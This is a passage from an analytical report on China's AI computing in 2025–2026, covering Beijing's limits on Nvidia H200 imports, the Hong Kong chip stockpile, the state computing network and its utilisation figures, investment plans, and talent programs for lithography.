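The pressure grew after Washington agreed in July 2025 to let H20 sales resume. That month, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times later reported that the remark had offended senior Chinese leaders. The security summons came about two weeks after the remark. In August, officials advised companies against the H20, especially for government work, and according to The Standard, sales were effectively blocked from around then.

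In September the internet regulator told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders, the Financial Times reported, again citing unnamed people. Nvidia had also designed this chip for China, and it needed no US licence. The newspaper reported that regulators had asked Chinese chipmakers to compare their products with Nvidia's and concluded that the domestic ones were as good as anything Washington allowed Nvidia to sell in China.

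That conclusion gave officials a simple reason to refuse both chips, but it no longer held once President Trump offered the H200 in December. The H200 has roughly six times the performance of the H20, and Chinese companies soon ordered more than 2 million at about $27,000 each, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock.

### The H200 in 2026

In early January Chinese officials asked some companies to pause their H200 orders. *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders* (Nusca, 2026) links the request to a coming requirement to buy domestic chips. The customs instruction followed the same week Washington formally opened the way for sales. Officials were discussing exemptions for research and universities.

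The approvals later that month went to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, while other companies waited for theirs, according to The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidia's H200*. They had little immediate effect. Beijing was still deciding what conditions to attach, and one person said the licences were so restrictive that customers were not placing orders.

By May the United States had approved sales to about ten Chinese companies. That month Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that the H200 had earned the company nothing in China and that she did not know whether Beijing would allow any imports.

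Beijing relaxed its position in July. The Information reported that officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models, while prioritizing Chinese processors for inference. The total might be less than 200,000, under half of what Beijing had reportedly approved in January. A company had to state how many chips it needed and explain why Chinese chips would not meet its needs. In *Game-changer?*, Feng (2026) quotes analysts who call this a "middle-ground solution" that would ease the shortage of training chips while Chinese manufacturers improved their own.

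ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by mid-August. The United States had cleared them to buy up to 100,000 each, but Beijing wanted them to keep the chips outside the mainland to protect domestic chipmakers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Regulators told companies they could ship the chips to Hong Kong.

By early November, about 600,000 Nvidia chips were waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese import approval, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each by then. On 17 November, Kress, who was briefly Nvidia's interim chief executive after Huang resigned, announced that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips to China and had no current plans to resume, AsiaOne reported.

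| 2026 | Figure or event | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| January | Beijing approves more than 400,000 H200s | Four unnamed people |
| July | Beijing may allow fewer than 200,000 | Two unnamed people |
| July | "Very few" have shipped to the mainland or Hong Kong | US official Jeffrey Kessler, to Congress |
| August | About 10,000 each reach ByteDance and Tencent | Two unnamed people |
| November | About 600,000 wait in Hong Kong | Two unnamed people |
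| November | Nvidia reports $2.4 billion of sales in a quarter, then a halt | Colette Kress, on an earnings call |

None of these figures comes from a named Chinese official. The anonymous accounts somewhat support one another, since the Financial Times and Reuters both reported deliveries of about 10,000 chips, but the two outlets may have spoken to the same people.

The estimate of 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong is harder to reconcile with the on-record statements. At $27,000 each, that many chips would cost about $16 billion, while $2.4 billion would buy only about 90,000. Kessler's testimony, which Quaggin reported, also means that nearly all of the 600,000 must have reached Hong Kong after mid-July. Either the estimate is too high or Nvidia had not yet recorded most of these chips as sales. The second explanation is plausible because Tom's Hardware reported in August that Nvidia was holding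 about 500,000 H200s, built largely for Chinese customers, and these may well be mostly the same chips.

Nvidia's halt could have several causes. Many chips were already sitting in Hong Kong, so there was little point in sending more. Washington had announced its new rule on rented computing power the day before, and reports about Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese spy had put the company's China business under scrutiny. Harvey Jones, Nvidia's new chair, said that "national security dynamics" were changing its market, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The board also set up a committee to oversee national security risks and compliance with export controls. Nvidia may therefore remain cautious even though Huang returned as chief executive on 23 November, and even if Beijing becomes more willing to buy.

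### What the blocked chips would add

The H200 uses the same processor as the H100 but has more and faster memory. So 600,000 H200s would have about the same computing speed as 600,000 H100s, and would be somewhat more useful for work limited by memory.

China publishes no comparable figure for its installed AI chips, but one can be calculated from Institute for Progress estimates cited by EconoTimes. The think tank expects smuggled chips to reach about 1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 and puts them at 22% of the AI computing power available to China. The total would then be about 4.5 million, and the Hong Kong chips would increase it by 13%. Excluding the 23% that Chinese companies rent abroad leaves about 3.5 million H100-equivalents inside China, which the Hong Kong chips would increase by 17%.

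The Hong Kong stockpile looks larger when compared with an older estimate of China's computing power. Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, about a third of the Chinese total through 2025, implies that China had about 2 million at the start of 2026. The Hong Kong chips would have added 30% to that. The lower percentages better reflect the situation in November, but the 30% figure suggests how much computing power Beijing gave up by not admitting H200s early in the year.

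The chips would probably matter more for training than these percentages suggest, because much of China's existing capacity is less suitable for it. They could fill 12 clusters of 50,000 chips each, but the total Beijing was considering in July was less than half the number of newer Blackwell chips that a single data center can use.

Delay also costs money because AI chips become outdated quickly. If an H200 is useful for five years and loses value evenly, $16 billion worth of them would lose about $270 million a month sitting in a warehouse. Nvidia would bear much of that loss if it still owns the chips, and Chinese companies would be unable to use them in the meantime.

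The H200 has become scarce and expensive in mainland China. One unnamed person told Reuters that by the end of October sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Eight chips at $27,000 each would cost $216,000, although a server also contains other processors, memory and networking equipment.

This was an asking price, and EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) notes that it does not confirm a sale. The article also cites better evidence, a university's procurement record of 21 October that lists two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, about 2.4 times the $27,000 price. Eight cards at the university's price would cost 3.5 million yuan, so some buyers may be paying much less than the highest quotes. Prices have risen partly because of Beijing's import limits, but also because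 demand for AI has grown quickly and smugglers charge more when American enforcement tightens.

### How companies respond

Chinese companies have mostly avoided complaining openly. According to MERICS, the large technology companies are cautious about signaling their need for Nvidia chips because the subject is politically sensitive. Yet by October 2026 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards at about $11,400 each, for a total of more than $35 billion, BNN Bloomberg reports, citing two unnamed people. Orders from all Chinese customers exceeded 6 million.

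The RTX Pro 5500 is a workstation card, designed for powerful desktop computers, and it complies with US export rules. Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* that Nvidia blames the rush of Chinese orders on US curbs it calls outdated. Workstation cards generally lack the very fast direct connections that join data center chips into one large machine, so they are better for running models or training small ones than for training the largest.

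Beijing wants companies to use Chinese chips for inference, but they are trying to buy millions of American cards suited to that work. Officials stopped purchases of the similar RTX Pro 6000D in 2025, when they considered domestic chips good enough, but there are no reports that they have done the same with the 5500.

For now, Nvidia's production is the tighter limit. One person told Reuters that the company might fill only 5% to 10% of the orders, and another said it could make at most 3 million of the cards worldwide in 2027. According to Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026), Chinese buyers later expected to receive only tens of thousands by early 2027, about 1% of what they had ordered. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* also attributes the shortfall to supply. The orders probably overstate what companies need, since a buyer who expects to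 receive a tenth of an order has reason to ask for more.

Other companies use intermediaries. Three people told Reuters that small quantities of H200s had moved through intermediaries and by indirect routes. Sellers also offer servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which are subject to US export controls, for more than 20 million yuan each. Traders are reportedly stockpiling restricted chips because a criminal investigation into the Singapore company Megaspeed and a smuggling prosecution involving the server maker Supermicro have made buyers expect a wider crackdown.

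Beijing's limits on licensed chips help smugglers. A company that cannot import an H200 under an American licence may buy the same chip from a trader at two or three times the price, and neither Huawei nor the Chinese treasury receives the markup. A high import tariff would give Chinese chipmakers similar protection and raise revenue, but Beijing would have to publish the tariff.

Companies can also divide their work as officials want, training models on Nvidia chips and running them on Chinese ones. Training needs thousands of chips working together, while small groups of chips can handle separate inference requests independently. Engineers can adapt a finished model to Huawei's software once and then run it millions of times, whereas the code for training experiments keeps changing.

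The division is not strict, however, because developers increasingly train models by having them attempt problems and learn from the results, which requires a great deal of inference during training. Maintaining software for two kinds of hardware also takes engineers' time, which large companies can spare more easily than start-ups.

### Whether keeping Nvidia out builds a Chinese industry

Some Chinese chips already rival certain Nvidia products, but developers used to Nvidia's reliable software have been reluctant to switch, according to Free Malaysia Today. Official pressure can move many buyers to domestic chips at once. This should bring Chinese chipmakers the same revenue and software fixes that critics of the US controls expect them to gain from China being cut off from US chips.

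Official pressure seems to work best on smaller buyers. According to MERICS, companies with less acute computing needs are moving towards domestic chips. They lose less by switching from Nvidia.

Critics of the import limits can reply that Chinese chipmakers no longer lack customers. Huawei already cannot meet domestic demand. SMIC is running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for the latest chips, according to *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). If Huawei can sell every chip SMIC makes for it, blocking H200 imports leaves some AI developers without chips and does not increase Huawei's sales this year.

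The reply is convincing for the next year or two but weaker after that. A new chip factory takes years to build and pay off, and its investors will worry that Nvidia might return and take its customers. Keeping Nvidia out reduces that risk and lets Chinese designers charge more in the meantime. But SMIC's main difficulty is getting foreign equipment, which a protected market doesn't directly solve.

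Even people close to the Chinese chip industry accept the need for some imports. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, has said that importing advanced chips can relieve pressure from AI research demand, although his association represents companies that would benefit from less foreign competition. Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai lawyer who specialises in export controls, told the South China Morning Post that domestic chips were unlikely to fill the gap soon.

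The shortage affects some companies more than others. Benjamin Ho of Maybank, a Malaysian bank, expects companies to compete fiercely for computing power, with Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba doing best because they invested early in data centers and hardware. Start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax would have to rent computing power from these rivals. The policy may therefore weaken AI start-ups, though it is meant to protect young chip companies.

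### What the November rule changes for Beijing

Until November, Beijing could keep Nvidia chips out of the mainland with fairly little harm to Chinese companies because they could rent the chips abroad. Telling companies to leave their licensed H200s outside the mainland also relied on their being able to use chips abroad. Hong Kong was a poor place for the H200s because, as Tom's Hardware points out, it cannot power them. At up to 700 watts each, 600,000 H200s need about 420 megawatts, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers.

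The US rule now requires licenses for large data centers abroad that serve Chinese companies, so China's own import limits hurt Beijing more. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress expected the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad to grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. The Hong Kong chips could replace a third of that growth. Letting them into China is probably the quickest remedy, but Beijing may not be able to decide this alone. If Nvidia still owns most of the chips, its halt on shipments may also cover them.

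The rule also strengthens the case for refusing American chips. Tan Kong Yam, an economist at Singapore's Nanyang Technological University, told Kok and colleagues that China had learned not to depend on the goodwill of individual American executives. Analysts expect the rule to turn domestic chips from a back-up plan into a priority for Chinese companies. That would fit the view that denial spurs self-reliance, though more urgent demand alone cannot enable SMIC to make many more chips.

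Washington and Beijing have each blocked sales of some Nvidia chips in China. Washington bars the Blackwell data center chips. Beijing stopped sales of the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, and was the main obstacle to H200 sales until Nvidia halted shipments. Beijing acted after Washington had shown in October 2022 that it could cut off supply, so these moves do not prove that Beijing would have excluded Nvidia without US controls.

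Beijing's treatment of the Hong Kong stockpile should help show its priorities. If it admits most of the chips now that renting abroad is harder, its import limits depend on available supply, as expected of a government hedging between AI developers and chipmakers. If it could admit them but keeps them out while its leading labs fall behind, it is putting self-reliance ahead of the labs' progress, as it would in a crash program. NDRC approval figures, or customs data that separated AI accelerators from other chips, would let outsiders check this without relying on unnamed sources.

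## State computing networks

China's government is linking data centers across the country so that a company in Shanghai can use idle chips in Gansu, more than a thousand kilometers away. Observers disagree about whether the effort partly makes up for the chips China cannot buy or has mostly produced data centers that few customers want.

In the DigiChina collection, Kendra Schaefer describes the network as a way to send work to underused data centers. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, a commentary from an Australian think tank, argues that the program led provinces to compete to build data centers, many of which may become stranded assets. Both can be right, since pooling computing power is most useful when many chips are idle. The network's value depends largely on whether those chips suit the work that Chinese AI companies need done.

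### How the network developed

The network grew out of East Data, West Computing, a program Beijing launched on 17 February 2022, eight months before the broad US chip controls. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), an analysis for an Estonian think tank, traces the idea to an NDRC plan of March 2020. Most demand for computing comes from the rich coastal provinces, where land and electricity are expensive, while the west has cheap wind and solar power and cooler air. The program therefore began largely as energy and regional policy, and the need to stretch scarce chips came later.

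China's national computing network has eight regional hubs: Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta, Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao, Chengdu-Chongqing, Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia. Beijing wants companies to build large data centers in ten clusters within these hubs. *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network* (Wang and Wu, 2026) reports that the hubs held more than 80% of China's AI computing capacity by the end of March 2026. Three of the hubs cover the main coastal regions, so this share does not show that capacity has moved west.

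The national integrated computing network adds monitoring, faster lines and shared scheduling to these data centers. In April 2026 the leadership made it one of "six networks" of basic infrastructure, alongside water and electricity, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). The six networks are meant to raise domestic demand and steady economic growth, so the computing network is partly a stimulus project.

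Monitoring is the most advanced part of these networks. Wang and Wu report that a system at Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen tracks about 72% of the country's AI computing capacity. A separate national marketplace has more than 10,000 business users and 2,000 computing products. Monitoring can show that a chip is idle, but it does not give anyone else the right to use it.

Gao Wen, the laboratory's director, expects that over the next five years the network will coordinate tasks only within companies or between cooperating ones, according to Cheng (2026), in *National computing grid to become 'public utility'*. Moving work freely between providers, without users noticing, could take one or two decades. Officials have set the much more modest goal of connecting public computing power nationwide under common standards by 2028.

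The network also has three zones where planners coordinate data centers with power supply. Carnegie China's *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (2026) suggests that Beijing wants data centers to absorb surplus renewable electricity. Inner Mongolia offers green power at about 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour, and 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies had set up there by mid-2026, according to Xinhua.

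### What happens when a job goes west

Suppose a company in Shanghai wants to adapt an AI model to its own records. It tells the scheduling platform how many chips it needs, of what type, by when and at what price. The platform finds a data center with enough suitable chips free. The company sends its data to the center, which loads the model and the right software, runs the job and returns the results.

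Moving the data can be slow and expensive. Sending 100 terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second line takes more than nine days. Renting such a private line costs about 160,000 yuan a month, which Hanso says can be 75% of the total cost of some computing tasks. Some routes are also indirect. Data from Qingyang, in eastern Gansu, goes west to Lanzhou and then back east through Xi'an.

Cheap electricity does little to offset this when the chips are expensive. An H100 server near Beijing rented for 96,000 yuan a month in November 2026, according to *AI算力持续短缺 算力租赁行业量价齐升* (2026), an article on the Chinese finance site CFi.CN. The eight-chip server draws roughly 10 kilowatts, or 7,200 kilowatt-hours a month. According to The Strategist, solar power costs as little as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour in the west and as much as 0.43 in parts of the east. Even that difference would save only about 1,700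 yuan a month, less than 2% of the rent. A customer would need more than 90 servers for the savings to cover one private line. The savings would offset more of the line's cost for large data centers that share their lines, and for domestic chips that use more electricity.

Network delay, the time a message takes to arrive, is less of an obstacle than critics suggest. Light needs about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers of fiber. The program aimed for a delay of no more than 20 milliseconds by 2025. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), by CAICT, the industry ministry's research academy, says connections between the hubs have basically reached this target. A project manager told Reuters (2025) that many facilities, especially in the remote west, had not. Both accounts may be accurate, because traffic between a user and a data center also crosses local networks.

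A 20-millisecond delay in reaching western data centers is within the usual limits that CAICT gives, about 50 milliseconds for text chat and 200 for generating images or video. The Strategist argues that distance rules out these data centers for inference with real-time users, but that argument is stronger for financial trading or remote surgery.

The examples in state media mostly involve short distances. Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026) describes a satellite ground station in Lichuan, Hubei, that benefits from an AI computing center next door. Wang and Wu describe a Hubei hospital that analyzes scans over a carrier's network within the province. Many data centers in western China have mainly stored data instead of processing it, and Hanso notes that Chinese analysts call the result "East Data, West Storage".

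### Why training is harder to spread

When chips train a large model, each group of chips processes part of the data and calculates corrections to the model. The groups must combine their corrections before continuing, often every few seconds, so one slow connection or chip delays all the others.

Training adjusts the numbers in a model, called parameters. For a model with 70 billion parameters, a full set of corrections at 16 bits each takes up 140 gigabytes. Sending it would take about 19 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second line and 1.4 seconds over an 800-gigabit-per-second line. Engineers can compress the corrections or exchange them less often, but ordinary rented lines are still far too slow.

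Chinese carriers have had good results with much faster lines. CAICT reports that China Unicom trained a model across 300 kilometers with at least 95% of the effective computing power of a single cluster. China Mobile reached more than 98% with a 70-billion-parameter model in a trial of 800-gigabit links. According to CAICT, even a well-run single cluster uses about 40–50% of its chips' theoretical speed in training. Both carriers own their lines and could prepare the equipment at each site.

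Different types of chips are hard to use together, even over faster lines. Nvidia's and Huawei's chips need different software and finish the same step at different speeds, so the faster ones are left idle. They can also round numbers differently, which makes errors harder to trace. *Tech war* (Che, 2024) reports that domestic chips of different brands are also difficult to combine, especially in clusters of more than 10,000. Local governments have often bought whatever chips were available or favoured by officials, so the national network contains a wide mix.

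Chen Yili, an engineer at CAICT, told a conference in 2025 that users of the planned national cloud would not need to worry about which chips it used. That is realistic for inference but much less so for training. One task on an official research list, the Shantou government's *算力强基揭榜行动任务榜单*, is to build a platform by 2026 that hides differences between chips and can run training steadily for 30 days on 10,000 of them. Another is to manage different chips across regions. The inclusion of these tasks suggests that companies had not yet solved these problems.

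The network is therefore most useful for inference and for adapting smaller models. CAICT says a data center with a few hundred PFLOPS, equal to a few hundred H100s, can adapt models with up to tens of billions of parameters. Labs that train the largest models need single clusters of at least 10,000 advanced chips, so facilities of that size matter more to them than thousands of smaller ones that share a marketplace. China had 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips each in June 2026, according to CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power* (2026).

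Commercial cloud companies also pool chips, and Schaefer notes that the new five-year plan encourages organizations to use their services. She cites CAICT figures that put China's cloud utilization rate at about 28%, compared with roughly 60% in the United States. Many state companies and agencies still run their own small data centers, which compete for the same AI chips. Moving that work to Alibaba's or Huawei's cloud may save more chips than connecting all the small centers.

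### Two trillion yuan or four

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centers over five years. State firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of them, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026). Capacity's *China plans $295bn state-directed AI buildout* (2026) reports that domestic suppliers would provide at least 80% of the technology, including AI chips.

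The USD 295 billion figure may not be new. Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that officials gave the same figure in January 2025, when they issued guidelines on national data infrastructure. However, officials were then projecting all the investment the construction would attract, whereas Capacity says the June figure excludes private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent.

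Seven weeks after the Bloomberg report, the NDRC gave a figure twice as large, and in September the industry ministry, MIIT, gave another.

| Amount, yuan | Date | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion | January 2025 | Total investment in national data infrastructure over five years | Official projection |
| 2 trillion | June 2026 | State-led data centers over five years | Draft plan, from unnamed people |
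| 4 trillion | July 2026 | New direct investment in computing networks, 2026–2030 | NDRC projection |
| 3.8 trillion | September 2026 | Information infrastructure to the end of 2030 | MIIT plan |

The simplest explanation is that the NDRC's 4 trillion yuan includes both state-led and private data centers. Private companies would then invest about 2 trillion, or 400 billion a year. This is plausible, since Alibaba alone promised in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion over three years on cloud and AI infrastructure.

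NDRC spokesperson Jiang Yi said the investment would come mainly from enterprises, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). Enterprises include state-owned companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom, so the money need not be mainly private. The Next Web's *China is drafting a $295bn plan to build AI data centres* (2026) also lists government debt among the draft plan's funding sources.

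MIIT's figure of 3.8 trillion is harder to reconcile with the others. It is for information infrastructure, which should include telecoms networks as well as computing, yet it is slightly smaller than the NDRC's figure for computing alone. MIIT may be counting only investment by the telecoms industry. In any case, the amounts overlap too much to add together.

It is also unclear how planners would measure the 80% share. If it covers all equipment, a data center could meet the target with Chinese servers, cables and cooling while using foreign AI chips. If it applies to the AI chips alone, the target is looser than the reported 2025 ban on foreign AI chips in state-funded data centers.

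The NDRC's total would average about $118 billion a year. American companies plan to spend $725 billion on AI in 2026 alone, according to Capacity, although building is cheaper in China. The NDRC's planned spending is still far above recent direct state purchases. State investment in computing centers rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024, by Reuters' count of procurement documents. That tenfold increase followed the US controls, but also the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

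### What 2,185 EFLOPS means

China reported 2,185 EFLOPS of AI ("intelligent") computing capacity at the end of June 2026. Xinhua (2026), in the statistics bureau's newspaper, gives the figure at 16-bit precision (FP16). Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 989 trillion 16-bit calculations a second, so the total is equivalent to 2.2 million H100s. Nvidia also advertises a rate twice as high for calculations that skip certain zeros, and dividing by that rate would give 1.1 million.

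Precision matters because chips calculate faster with shorter numbers. Huawei's new system of 1,024 Ascend chips provides 1 EFLOPS at 8 bits and 2 EFLOPS at 4 bits, according to Yang (2026), in *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代*. Some older Chinese totals, such as 268 EFLOPS for September 2024, are at 32 bits and include ordinary computing as well as AI. Comparing them with the 2026 figure greatly exaggerates the growth.

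Comparable figures show capacity of 788 EFLOPS in June 2025, 1,590 at the end of that year and 1,882 in March 2026. Capacity doubled in six months, then grew by about 300 EFLOPS in the next quarter. The rise in late 2025 may partly reflect more complete counting, as the figures come from different agencies.

MIIT presents the total as national, so it should include private companies' chips in China but not those they rent abroad. It is unclear how fully it covers smuggled chips, since their owners have good reason not to report them. The end-2025 figure is equivalent to 1.6 million H100s, about a fifth below the 2 million implied by Epoch AI's estimates. The official total measures what the chips could do at full speed, including idle ones.

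Using these chips for an extra 10% of the time would add computing power equal to about 220,000 H100s, more than a third of the computing power in the H200 stockpile waiting in Hong Kong. This assumes there is suitable work for every type of chip.

MIIT's plan sets a target of 9,800 EFLOPS by the end of 2030, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). Capacity would need to grow about 40% a year to reach it, compared with 177% in the year to June 2026. That is an undemanding target for a supposed crash program, though Chinese planners may have chosen one they expect to beat.

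### Idle data centers and the 2026 shortage

Reports of idle data centers appeared well before the current shortage. In April 2024, an official at the State Information Center, an NDRC research body, warned that many places were building to suit suppliers' sales plans. In October 2024, Che reported that some government-backed data centers stood idle because they were too small or too far from major cities. In March 2025, Chinese news outlets reported that up to 80% of new computing resources were unused, according to AIwire's *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025), which summarises an MIT Technology Review investigation.

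The published rates measure different things:

| Published | Rate | What it measures | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Under 5% | Use of ordinary processors in privately held servers | Che |
| March 2025 | As little as 20% | Use of newly built computing resources | AIwire |
| July 2025 | 20–30% | Data center use, estimated by four unnamed people | Reuters |
| November 2025 | 34–41% | Rack use in the Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei clusters | Hanso |
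| July 2026 | 71.4% | Rack use at computing facilities nationwide | CCTV News |

The Chinese term behind the 2026 figure of 71.4% refers to the share of rack space that holds equipment, and a full rack can contain idle chips. The figure also covers the whole country, while Hanso's covers three western clusters with particular problems. The table therefore does not show that use rose from under 5% to 71.4%.

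Beijing tightened its control over local projects in early 2025. The NDRC began a nationwide review, applied stricter checks to data centers planned after 20 March and barred local governments from taking part in small projects. One person told Reuters that new projects would need an agreement with a buyer and a minimum rate of use. Local governments had already become more cautious. Reuters counted more than 100 cancelled projects in the 18 months to mid-2025, compared with 11 in 2023. The Strategist reports that Beijing barred new large data centers in cities where existing ones run below 50% of capacity. Zhongwei, in Ningxia, now pays builders only once they have found customers and installed equipment.

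Local governments still plan large expansions despite these checks. Zhongwei aims to have 800 EFLOPS by 2027, more than the whole country had in June 2025, though Hanso doubts this is feasible. Inner Mongolia plans to invest 731.1 billion yuan in computing, but projects already operating make up only 7.46% of that, according to Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026). Trivium puts the region's current capacity at 277 EFLOPS, roughly as much as a single xAI campus in Memphis. It also asks whether such expansion conflicts with Beijing's orders against wasteful building. Ding, the vice premier in charge of technology policy, encouraged the construction on a visit in May, so local officials are being encouraged to build while under orders to avoid waste.

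Demand rose sharply in 2026. CFi.CN reports that the monthly rent for an H100 server in the Beijing region rose 48% between June and November, from 65,000 yuan to 96,000. The market research firm SemiAnalysis disputes the idea that China's data centers are empty. It counts more than 24 gigawatts of capacity and says that the largest cloud company leases a fifth of the national total (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, 2026).

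Despite the shortage of advanced capacity, Liang (2026) reported in July in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* that part of the lower- and mid-tier capacity remained underused because of incompatible software, poor scheduling and weak links between owners and customers. As late as November, a manager at a Shanghai network company said that "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time", according to *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (Yicai Global, 2026).

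Some small data centers have found customers. CAICT says that one in Lichuan filled more than 80% of its capacity within three months of offering DeepSeek's models, and that another in Ningbo also runs above 80%. CAICT chose these as success stories, but they suggest that a modest data center can do well with local customers and working software.

So far, pooling seems to have eased the shortage much more for inference and smaller models than for training the largest ones. Beijing could test this with data it already collects on how many hours each type of chip is busy and how much work moves between regions. Those figures would show whether the network is sending work to idle data centers or only listing them.

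## Talent programs and the lithography project

Pooling gets more work out of the chips China already has, but to make better ones it needs lithography machines that foreign companies are not allowed to sell it. Beijing is hiring people who know how those machines work so that China can build its own. People close to China's secret project to build an EUV machine expect it to produce working chips by about 2030, but South Korean specialists doubt that China will have a commercially useful machine within ten years.

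### From Thousand Talents to Qiming

The Communist Party launched the Thousand Talents Program in 2008 to bring scientists and engineers to China from abroad. Employers had to find work for a recruit's foreign spouse or pay the equivalent of a local salary, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Chip war*. The program had attracted 5,208 people by 2015, and national and local programs together recruited at least 60,000 between 2008 and 2016, according to Khang's *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2025). Khang works for Strider Technologies, which sells companies protection against this kind of recruitment, but the figures come from Chinese official sources and an Australian think tank. China's talent drive, like its chip fund, was well under way before the ZTE ban.

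Beijing stopped promoting the program in 2018, when the US began investigating scientists who had joined it. Two years later, Beijing quietly revived it, mainly as Qiming ("Enlightenment"), under the industry ministry, MIIT. This account comes from Reuters' *China quietly recruits overseas chip talent as US tightens curbs* (2023), which draws on three unnamed people and more than 500 government documents. Qiming covers sensitive fields such as semiconductors, and the government does not name the people selected.

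| Program | Terms | Known results |
|---|---|---|
| Thousand Talents, national, 2008–2018 | Payments, research money and help for families | 5,208 recruits by 2015 |
| Qiming, national, from about 2020 | Signing bonus, typically 3–5 million yuan, and a home-purchase subsidy | Thousands of applicants; number recruited unknown |
| Kunpeng, Zhejiang province, from 2019 | In the city of Wenzhou, up to 200 million yuan per person, including start-up funding and housing | 48 recruits by June 2022, with a goal of 200 in five years |

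Cities also pay those who introduce candidates. Huzhou, in Zhejiang, offered employers up to 1.5 million yuan for a successful Qiming candidate. One headhunting firm promised "diamonds, bags, cars, and houses".

The largest sums are probably rare. Wenzhou's party office assigned 85 million yuan to Kunpeng and similar programs in 2022, less than half the maximum for a single recruit. Results seem modest in the few places that reported them. The small city of Zhuji said in October 2022 that it had more than 200 applicants, mostly for Qiming, but that only eight of the previous year's successful candidates had come back to China. People familiar with the programs told Reuters that many chip experts abroad distrusted China's politics or feared an American investigation. Chinese companies offered some of these experts jobs in foreign offices instead.

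Broader data on returning scientists are mixed. According to ICAS, the number of scientists of Chinese descent leaving the United States rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and the share going to China rose from 48% to 67%. About 1,760 therefore went to China in 2021, about four times as many as in 2010. But the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that, of 100 leading Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did and ten had left for Chinese employers. Neither count covers chip engineers, and a lithography project may depend more on a few dozen specialists than on thousands of returnees.

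### Graduates, vacancies and the K visa

Most of the people China needs will have to come from its own universities. A 2021 report by a government think tank and the China Semiconductor Industry Association forecast a shortage of about 200,000 chip workers in 2023. By the report's count, about 210,000 people graduated in suitable subjects in 2020, but only about 14% of them entered the industry. At that rate, some 29,000 a year, filling 200,000 posts would take about seven years even if nobody left the industry.

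At the end of 2020 the education authorities made integrated circuits a first-level discipline, the top category in China's degree system. The subject had been a branch of electronics. Universities could now give it separate departments, student places and doctorates, and Tsinghua and Peking University opened chip schools in 2021. This helps with training but does little about the other 86%, many of whom could earn more in software or finance. In *The Training, Education, and Deployment of Semiconductor/IC Talent in China*, Simon (2023) quotes a former deputy head of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' microelectronics institute, who called the path for chip professionals "an arduous one".

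Pay has since improved greatly at the most successful companies. The accelerator designer Cambricon released shares worth an average of 5.57 million yuan to each of a group of core staff, more than a typical Qiming bonus, according to The Next Web's *China's AI and chip firms are handing out shares* (2026). Share schemes cover 85% of the workforce at Cambricon and more than 97% at the toolmaker AMEC. Investors fund much of this by bidding up the shares, so by protecting the domestic market from Nvidia, Beijing also helps Chinese chip companies keep their engineers.

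China introduced the K visa on 1 October 2025 for young foreigners in science and technology. According to *China to Launch New Type of Visa for Young Science, Technology Professionals* (2025), it offers easier terms than China's 12 other ordinary visas on the number of entries, validity and length of stay, and applicants do not need an invitation from a Chinese employer. Liu noted in *China creates new visa for young STEM talent in national tech drive* that the State Council did not define who qualifies when it announced the visa. The visa is unlikely to help much with lithography, where China is looking for people with decades of experience.

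### Limits on leaving

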